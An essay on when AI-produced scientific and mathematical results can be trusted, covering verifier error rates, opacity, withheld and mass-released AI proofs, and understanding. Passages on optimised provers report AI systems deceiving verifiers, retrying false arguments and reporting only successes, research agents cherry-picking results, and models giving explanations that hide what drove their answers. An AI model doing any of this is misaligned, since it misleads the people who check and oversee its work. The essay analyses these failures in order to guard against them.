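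The length of an argument can by itself greatly affect how likely it is to contain a mistake. Suppose that a system writes out arguments and gets one step in 10,000 wrong, at random. About 99 per cent of its 100-step arguments will contain no mistake. For arguments of 10,000 steps, the figure is 37 per cent, and for arguments of 100,000 steps it is about one in 22,000. Someone who checked only the short arguments would see an excellent record, yet nearly all the longest ones would contain a mistake.

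Length was the only difference in that example, so the error rate for long arguments could be calculated from the rate for short ones. Often the error rate on unchecked cases can't be calculated from the checked ones, because two methods that agree on every checked case may disagree on the next. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that calls every number of this form prime would get the first 40 cases right, and so would a program that tests whether each number is prime.

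Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, describes the same problem in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Training often produces many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Developers call this underspecification. They can't easily tell in advance which networks will fail, because nobody can work out what rule a network has learned by reading its numbers.

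Duede adds that extreme cases are common in many kinds of real data. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, practically no value lies more than 10 from the middle. In the standard Cauchy distribution, whose curve is also bell-shaped, about 6 per cent of values do. Even after a network has been tested on many extreme cases, new ones will arise that are unlike any of them. He concludes that test results alone can't justify scientists' reliance on a network.

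In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns of a related mistake, which she calls "inference by false ascent". Scientists have a history of taking a sign of credibility out of its original context and using it for another purpose, and she thinks this is especially likely to happen with AI tools that assess research. For example, if a tool was good at finding arithmetical mistakes in papers, and a journal treated a pass from it as evidence that the experiments were well designed, the journal would be relying on the tool's record on a different task.

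Knowing why a process works can make it more reasonable to trust it on claims that nobody can check. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every line of a proof, so its success on short proofs is some evidence that it will work on long ones, although a very long proof may trigger a bug that short ones don't. Scientists do not have comparable knowledge of how a neural network will treat a new kind of case.

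People can also measure how the error rate changes as questions get harder. They could test a system on questions that take experts an hour to check and on others that take a day, predict its error rate on questions that take a month, and then check those. A successful prediction would be some evidence that the trend continues, but the trend could still fail to hold for questions that nobody can check.

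### Must somebody understand the process?

Some philosophers think that a good record is not enough, however well people have tested it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, builds on Hardwig's view that scientists have to trust one another. She argues as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues. Trust is more than reliance, because someone who trusts can be betrayed, and only a person who is responsible for their actions can betray anyone.
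3. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers, not the bridge.
4. Nobody fully understands how certain AI systems reach their results, not even their developers.
5. So nobody can take full responsibility for these systems, and scientists who rely on them have no suitable person to trust.

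Koskinen worries about value judgements as well as mistakes. A program that looks for tumours in scans, for instance, has to balance missed tumours against false alarms. If training sets that balance and nobody chose it, there may be no one who can defend it.

Her argument applies only when people use an opaque system's output as evidence. She agrees that scientists may use such systems to find hypotheses if they then justify the hypotheses in another way. She also points out that human thought is opaque, but a scientist's justification for a claim has to be public and doesn't depend on how the scientist thought of it. The published proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this requirement, regardless of how Claude came up with its ideas. A neural network's classification of a galaxy usually comes with no such justification.

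Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold as a counterexample. Scientists use its predictions although nobody understands everything the network learned. Ortmann argues that this is reasonable because trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that AlphaFold is reliable in a given context.

This is a good answer to step 3. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they could take responsibility because they knew its effects. Ortmann's reply still depends on trustworthy people, but they have to understand the test rather than the network. The reply doesn't solve the extrapolation problem, since AlphaFold's blind test supports its predictions only for the kinds of protein and the conditions the test covered.

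John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has made a similar comparison. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he pointed out that crystallographers may find conditions in which a protein crystallises without fully understanding why those conditions work. But crystallographers can see whether they have a crystal, so the comparison supports using an opaque process mainly when people can check its output.

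Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, challenges step 5. He says "taking responsibility" for a system could mean either fully understanding how it works or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable. He thinks Koskinen's argument needs the first meaning, which he considers too demanding. Parents are responsible for a three-year-old without understanding everything that happens in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions.

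Peters also warns that her argument could give AI companies an excuse. If nobody can be responsible for an opaque system, its developers can't be blamed when it fails, even though they chose how to build it and whether to release it.

Peters is right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, but a company's promise to accept the blame for a wrong answer doesn't show that its answers are usually right. His second meaning requires the system to be reliable, so people still need evidence that it is. He acknowledges that developers and scientists have not yet agreed on rules for documenting and auditing these systems.

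### An instrument or an expert?

Scientists already rely on instruments and experts, and Ortmann's and Peters's replies suggest that they could rely on AI in much the same way. Duede argues that AI fits neither category. Some instruments, he says, work because of a physical law, as a thermometer does because mercury expands when it gets warmer. Others, such as simulations, work because they follow a procedure based on a theory. In both cases people know why the instrument should give the right answer, and often where it will stop working. A mercury thermometer, for example, stops working below about −39 °C because the mercury freezes.

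Scientists usually have no such knowledge of a neural network. They know how they trained it, but not which features of the data its answers depend on, so they can't predict where it will fail. Duede also rejects the comparison with experts, because scientists relate differently to a network's processing than to an expert's reasoning. They normally assume that an expert follows the accepted practices of her field, and a colleague can ask her to explain her reasoning. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe how the model got its answer.

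Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that the justification is of a new kind. Even if he is wrong, his distinction between kinds of instrument is useful for choosing a checker. A proof kernel is an instrument of his second kind, because people know the rules it follows. A language model used to check proofs is not, so people need much more evidence about its mistakes.

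### One verifier and two

How much a pass from a verifier is worth depends on its error rates and on how many of the claims it receives are true. Suppose that 10 per cent of claims are true, and that a verifier passes 99 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 1,000 are true and 9,000 are false. The verifier passes 990 true claims and 180 false ones, so the probability that a passed claim is true is

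*990 / (990 + 180) = 0.846,*

or about 85 per cent. The verifier is wrong about only 2 per cent of false claims, yet about one in seven of the claims it passes is false.

Suppose a second verifier with the same error rates checks every claim the first one passed. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes 2 per cent of the 180 false claims, or about four. If it tends to make the same mistakes and passes 90 per cent of the false claims, 162 get through.

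| Verifiers | True claims passed | False claims passed | Probability that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 180 | 85% |
| Two, independent | 980 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Two, the second repeating 90% of the first's false passes | 980 | 162 | 86% |

The second verifier adds almost nothing if it makes most of the same mistakes as the first, even though each has the same error rate when tested alone. To bring the probability up to 99 per cent, the second verifier would have to reject about 95 per cent of the false claims that the first one passed.

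People can measure how often a second verifier repeats the first one's mistakes by giving both the same planted false claims, but only the claims that the first verifier passes are informative. If the first passes 20 out of 1,000 and the second rejects all 20, the second could still be repeating up to 14 per cent of the first one's false passes (with 95 per cent confidence). The probability that a claim is true after both verifiers pass it might then be only about 97.5 per cent. Showing that it is at least 99 per cent would take about 2,650 planted claims, even if the second verifier rejected every false claim that the first had passed.

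All these figures also depend on 10 per cent of the claims being true. If only 1 per cent are, a claim that passes the first verifier has just a 33 per cent chance of being true.

### When the prover is optimised to pass

The 2 per cent rate is an average over the false claims that people used to measure it. It can change if the prover starts to submit different false claims, or different arguments for them, even if nobody alters the verifier. The calculation, however, treats the rate as a fixed property of the verifier.

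The simplest way to exploit this is to keep trying. Suppose that the prover can write 100 different arguments for the same false claim, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

*1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.*

If the prover reports only its successes, it can get 87 per cent of its false claims and nearly all of its true ones accepted. A pass would then raise the probability that a claim is true from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring the prover to report all of them, helps.

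A prover can also learn what the verifier gets wrong. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, colourful patch that could be printed and placed in almost any scene, and that made image classifiers report a toaster regardless of what else was there. Testing a classifier on a million ordinary photographs would not have revealed this, because none of them would have contained the patch. The classifier could have a tiny error rate on those photographs and still have a very high one on photographs with the patch. The Collatz file was the equivalent of the patch for proof kernels.

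Rewarding a model for passing verification can lead it to deceive the verifier, even if nobody intends the deception. This happened with Kenton and colleagues' model when it had no critic.

Developers can inflate a system's record in the same way without training it to deceive anybody. Durán notes that they can raise its accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings. If somebody tests 20 useless programs on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the best one will typically score about 59 per cent by luck. Anyone who saw only that score might think the program was slightly better than guessing, but it would score about 50 per cent on a fresh set of questions.

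There are two good ways to deal with a prover that is optimised to pass. One is to use a check, such as Freivalds's test, whose false-pass rate has a proven upper limit for every possible input, and to allow for the number of attempts. The other is to keep searching for inputs that fool the verifier, ideally with a system at least as capable as the prover, and to measure the false-pass rate again whenever the prover changes. Even if the search finds nothing, the verifier may still have a weakness that a better prover would find. Schmidt and Blatt likewise accept that deliberate attacks are a problem for Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence, so a system may need continuous testing.

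### Five criteria

The literature supports five criteria for relying on a process that nobody can inspect. None is enough alone, and each has a limit.

People should know how often the process passes false claims and rejects true ones when tested on planted cases. These error rates apply only to claims like the planted ones, and only until the prover learns to produce something different. Keeping the planted cases secret also helps, because it prevents developers from training on them.

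**Independent checks.** Agreement between checkers is strong evidence when they would probably make different mistakes. Durán and Formanek's robustness analysis therefore needs models with different structures. But checkers that look different can still share a weakness. For example, language models from different companies may have learned the same false belief from the same web pages, and simulations can agree because they all leave out the same physical process.

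If a process makes surprising predictions and people later find that they were right, it has passed a test that its developers could not prepare for. Somebody has to record all the predictions in advance, or people may remember only the successful ones. The results may also come too late to be useful, and the predictions that people can check may be easier to get right than those they can't.

We can measure how often a process is right only if its claims are precise enough for us to know what would make them wrong. "This man is a criminal" could mean that a court has convicted him or that he has broken a law, and a network might do well on one meaning and badly on the other. But making a claim precise can change it into a less important one. Durán gives the example of a program that defines health by normal biological measurements, although people's ideas of health also depend on their values.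 The program could be right about every measurement and still not answer a patient's question.

**Incentives to find mistakes.** A pass is stronger evidence if the checkers gain nothing by giving it and others would benefit from finding an error. This is the strongest part of Koskinen's case for accountability, and also a reason to use the independent certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt recommend. Certifiers also need oversight, since a company that pays for its own certificate can look for a lenient certifier. Good incentives don't make people competent, either. The A-Lab's researchers had their reputations at stake but still relied on software that failed to detect disorder.

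## Who must be able to repeat the check, and must anyone understand the result?

Anyone who distrusts a certifier can repeat the check if they can get the files. In September 2026 OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code together, and within a month outsiders had found that the two did not match. Alpöge released all his code for the Riemann hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled it by the next day. But in October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory and let five physicists decide when anyone else could see it.

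### The withheld proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. Experiments have confirmed its predictions very accurately, but nobody had proved that the theory, without approximations, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires that proof and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's proof does not address the mass gap, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

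Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI announced three results on 26 October and handled each differently. OpenAI published a theorem about waves for anyone to study. It also published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be, and asked a group that included the hypothesis's proposers to explain it. It gave the Yang–Mills material to a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, which would decide when to release it.

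The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine unpaid mathematicians who advise AI companies on releasing results, called for immediate publication. On 10 November the committee accepted the result and published about a million lines of Lean code, but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did "not claim to fully understand". On 25 November it released everything it had, with most of it marked as unassessed.

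Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, defend the delay. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. They think a short, fixed delay lets experts publish a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they concede that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and they have suspended the delays until physicists have discussed the matter.

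Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the secrecy did harm. OpenAI had said its material included "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026), he objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. No outsider could make that objection with confidence while the documents were secret. The committee compares its delay to the few days that a preprint server's moderators take to examine a paper. A reader of Woit's blog replied that moderators don't publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding its text.

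Woit also disputes whether the theorem answers the first half of the prize problem. Physicists can construct such a theory by replacing space and time with a grid and making the grid ever finer. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of these grid theories has a limit without determining what the limit is. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that converges, but this fact alone doesn't determine the limit. The limit of the grid theories might be a theory in which particles never interact. The official description of the problem therefore excludes existence proofs by compactness unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that OpenAI's result is a compactness proof that doesn't establish them.

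The committee and Woit could both be right. A limit might pass tests that identify it as Yang–Mills theory and still lack properties that the prize requires. A proof checker can't settle whether the theorem satisfies the clause, because that depends on what Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten meant by "existence" when they wrote the problem. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a very important milestone. Their judgement deserves weight, but neither fact shows that the theorem satisfies the clause.

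The committee did useful work on the formal statement, but other experts could have done the same work if they had had the code. According to Woit, people began using AI agents to derive written explanations from the code within hours of its release. Popper's requirement that different people be able to test a claim therefore seems right here too. Most people will never run the check, but they benefit if someone who doubts the result can run it.

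The advisory group would like outsiders to have access to the models as well as the proofs. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) quotes the group's view that ideally companies would not test advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. This request is reasonable for the sake of fairness and future research, but a proof that anyone can recheck is no weaker if companies refuse it.

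### 722 manuscripts

Publishing everything can mean publishing errors. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had formalised the main result in 300 of the remaining 719, or about 42 per cent.

Anyone can recheck those 300 formal proofs by machine, but a person still has to compare each formal statement with the one in the paper. The other 419 need human referees. If two referees spent 50 hours each on every paper, the reviews would take 41,900 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work by one person. The 50 hours is a guess, and some long technical papers take years to review.

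Unclear writing makes this harder. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". She also reports that OpenAI amended several papers because of mistakes that invalidated their results. When she asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, it called the paper a "serious hallucination". ChatGPT can also be wrong about proofs, so its answer is weak evidence against the paper and doesn't help a reader decide where to spend the 50 hours.

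The three withdrawn papers also show how a mistake spreads, since all three were withdrawn because of one wrong sign. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg warns that wrong results will multiply as people build new ones on them. Finding the wrong sign took a day, but the same error in a paper that nobody wanted to read might have gone unnoticed for years.

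### Cheap to write, costly to check

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that science has depended on papers being hard to write. Producing even a plausible bad paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged most people from trying. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce but not much easier to check. Ma calls the result "epistemic pollution", a build-up of papers, reviews and surveys that look like real contributions but that nobody can rely on.

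Suppose, with invented numbers, that referees have 6,000 hours a year to review 1,000 sound papers and 200 unsound ones, which gives them five hours per paper. If they accept all the sound papers and miss one unsound paper in ten, they accept 20 unsound ones, about 2 per cent of the papers they accept. Now suppose that AI raises the number of unsound papers to 5,000. The referees are as honest and skilled as before, but they have only one hour per paper. If they still accept all the sound papers but miss half of the unsound ones, they accept 2,500 unsound papers, about 71 per cent of the total accepted.

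Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI would solve this, even though it would write fewer bad papers and catch more mistakes. First, people who profit from publishing in bulk can keep using cheap, unreliable systems even when better ones exist. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody still has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. The second reason is less convincing, because a journal can run a checker on thousands of papers at once. But the checker would have to be good, and Ma cites tests in which automated systems missed most of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts.

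Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which support which. The author would do this once, so that readers don't each have to reconstruct the argument from prose. A referee who doubts an assumption could quickly see which conclusions depend on it. Ma has built only a prototype, though, and an AI system could produce a plausible blueprint for a bad paper as easily as it produces the paper, so someone would still have to look for weaknesses in the argument.

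Formal proof is the clearest exception to Ma's argument, because a machine can check a proof of 17 million lines in under half an hour. Formal proof can also filter papers, as the effort of writing them used to do. Woit, who is impatient with AI-generated papers, accepts that an unreadable paper may be worth working through if it has a Lean-checked proof of something new and important. He sees no such reason to read a long AI-generated paper in theoretical physics.

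### What an AI system should supply

Most scientific claims will never have a formal proof, so several researchers have asked what an AI system should supply with a claim to let others challenge it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want an "audit trail" that sets out the evidence, the tools the system used and how it decided which sources to accept. They also want the system to show how much weight it gave conflicting evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

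The last item in the audit trail is closest to what Popper meant by falsifiability. Suppose an AI system concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure, and adds that this conclusion would be wrong if patients who took the drug for six months did no better than those on a placebo. A doctor then knows which trial to run. The rest of the audit trail helps in judging the evidence so far, but the claim would be falsifiable without it.

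Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, puts more emphasis on records, arguing that software should automatically log each prompt, output and decision, along with the model's version and settings. Automatic checks would cover everything, people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and the most important claims would get a full review. A named person would be responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

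Mo gives a good reason for wanting logs. Luo and colleagues examined two systems that carry out research and write it up, and found faults such as choosing data sets on which a method did well and selecting results after seeing them. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them. A paper may contain no false sentence even if the agent that wrote it ran 200 experiments and reported only the best ten.

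Mo's estimate of the problem's size is less reliable. The research organisation METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. From this, Mo calculates that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. But an agent that can do longer tasks does not necessarily make proportionally more claims, and the estimate assumes that people get no better at checking, even with machines to help them.

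### Is the system's explanation true?

Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning a language model writes out may be a plausible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Asking a system how it reached its result may therefore not reveal how it did so.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the experiment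 shows that a fluent explanation can omit what determined the answer.

An explanation written by the system is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its result, unless someone has tested the explanation in this way. A log that other software made at the time is better evidence of what the system did, such as which programs it ran, though it may not show why.

A false account of the process does no harm if people can judge the result separately. Mo's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he had found the structure of benzene in a dream. The account has to be true only when the process is the evidence, as when an agent reports that it excluded certain patients from a trial before looking at their results.

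### Knowing that and knowing why

Even a perfect record of how a proof was discovered would not explain why the theorem is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should see their task as advancing human understanding of mathematics, rather than mainly as producing theorems. He thought people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it.

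Many mathematicians have repeated the argument since AI systems began solving famous problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026 lists certainty and understanding as separate things that a proof gives. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter describing problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They feared that mass-produced verdicts of "true" and "false" could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports.

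Terence Tao, one of the 25, went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding mathematics but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final solution, so a machine that solves a problem early may stop people from finding ideas they would have discovered while working on it. He concluded that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics in the long term.

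Mathematicians can keep exploring a problem after it is solved. They have found more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders that Gauss first proved in 1796. But Thurston's experience supports Tao. In the 1970s he proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was solving everything. He thought that plenty of good problems remained, and that he had published results without giving people enough background to join in. One field is weak evidence, but an AI system could have the same effect on many fields at once.

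A theorem that nobody understands can still be knowledge. A person who believes a true claim on good evidence can know it without knowing why it is true, as most people know that aspirin relieves pain. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan asked The Indian Express whether a theorem proved "in the woods" counts as proven if nobody can understand it. It does if the steps follow, and people can know that they do if they have checked the statement and have good evidence that the checker works. Sundararajan adds, more plausibly, that a result also contributes to mathematics through its intuition and techniques.

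Some theorems may have no explanation. The only known reason that 7,825 is the first number at which every red and blue colouring fails is an enormous list of cases. If mathematicians counted only theorems they understand as knowledge, they would have to say they don't know this one, even though they have better evidence for it than for many theorems in journals.

### What understanding is good for

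Understanding is a poor way to find a bad step in a long proof. Kempe's readers understood his argument and missed its error for eleven years. But understanding helps people find errors that a kernel can't detect, as when the Yang–Mills committee noticed that OpenAI's test was too weak. To notice this, the physicists needed to understand Yang–Mills theory, but they didn't need to fully understand the proof.

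Understanding a proof's main idea also provides an independent check. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis puts the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. A proof of the hypothesis that used only the symmetry would apply to their function too, so it would be wrong. A number theorist can therefore check whether a proof uses a property of the zeta function that the other function lacks. If it clearly does, the proof has passed a test that doesn't depend on software.

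People can also build on a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In a later version, testing a 300-digit number means repeating a short calculation with starting values up to about 950,000. Alpöge's library contains the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which the test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the test without reading the proof. But the library doesn't cover other L-functions, and finding out whether the proof's method works for them requires understanding why it works. If another AI system does that, the result might advance without any person understanding it.

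Explanation is the one use of a result that requires human understanding. If a student asks why a theorem is true and learns only that a program accepted the proof, her question has not been answered. An AI system may write the explanation, but a person must understand it before the question is answered.

### Unit distances

A case from May 2026 shows how people can recover understanding from an AI system's proof. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if one draws *n* dots on a flat page. A square grid does well if its spacing is right. For example,

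*1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24².*

Each of these four sums gives eight directions, such as 4 steps right and 33 up, or 33 left and 4 down. Every dot far enough from the edge therefore has 32 others at a distance of √1105 steps, and shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of sums grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. More exactly, he conjectured that for any ε above 0, the number of pairs one unit apart stays below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough.

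An OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many dots with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote their own exposition. The grid works because primes such as 5 split into two factors when one allows complex numbers, as in 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and each split gives more ways to reach the same distance. The new construction applies a similar idea in much larger number systems, so it can be seen as continuing Erdős's reasoning. The model's proof did not specify δ, but once people understood the argument, they could improve it. Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that δ = 0.014 works.

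Mathematicians working with the startup Axiom write an academic explanation for each formal proof its system produces, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

The unit distance proof was short enough for people to read, but the original Riemann proof was too long. The rewritten Riemann proof has 76,149 lines, which one person could read in about 160 working days at a line a minute. That reader would still rely on Mathlib's theorems, which many people have reviewed, and could read every line without seeing the main idea. Even so, one person may already be able to check a proof that no human could check in its first version, in November, so being uncheckable by humans can be temporary.

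### The million-dollar question

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize problem, has not decided what to do about the Riemann proof. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Since no journal had published a full account by December 2026, the institute could not award the prize for Riemann before the end of 2028. The Next Web reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

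The rules don't define general acceptance, and until now a definition was hardly necessary. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another prize problem, in 2002 and 2003. Three teams spent about three years filling in the details and wrote accounts of several hundred pages each, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Mathematicians accepted his proof by coming to understand it. With the Riemann proof, many accepted the theorem within days because of the checkers, before anyone could have understood the whole argument.

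The Riemann proof may already count as accepted if acceptance means agreement that the theorem is true, but not yet if it means that enough mathematicians can explain the proof to others. The two-year wait makes sense either way, because it gives people time to examine the statement, trace the sources of the ideas and write an exposition. The institute could then award the prize for a correct solution even if the exposition was still incomplete, since the problem requires only a proof, not one that people find illuminating.
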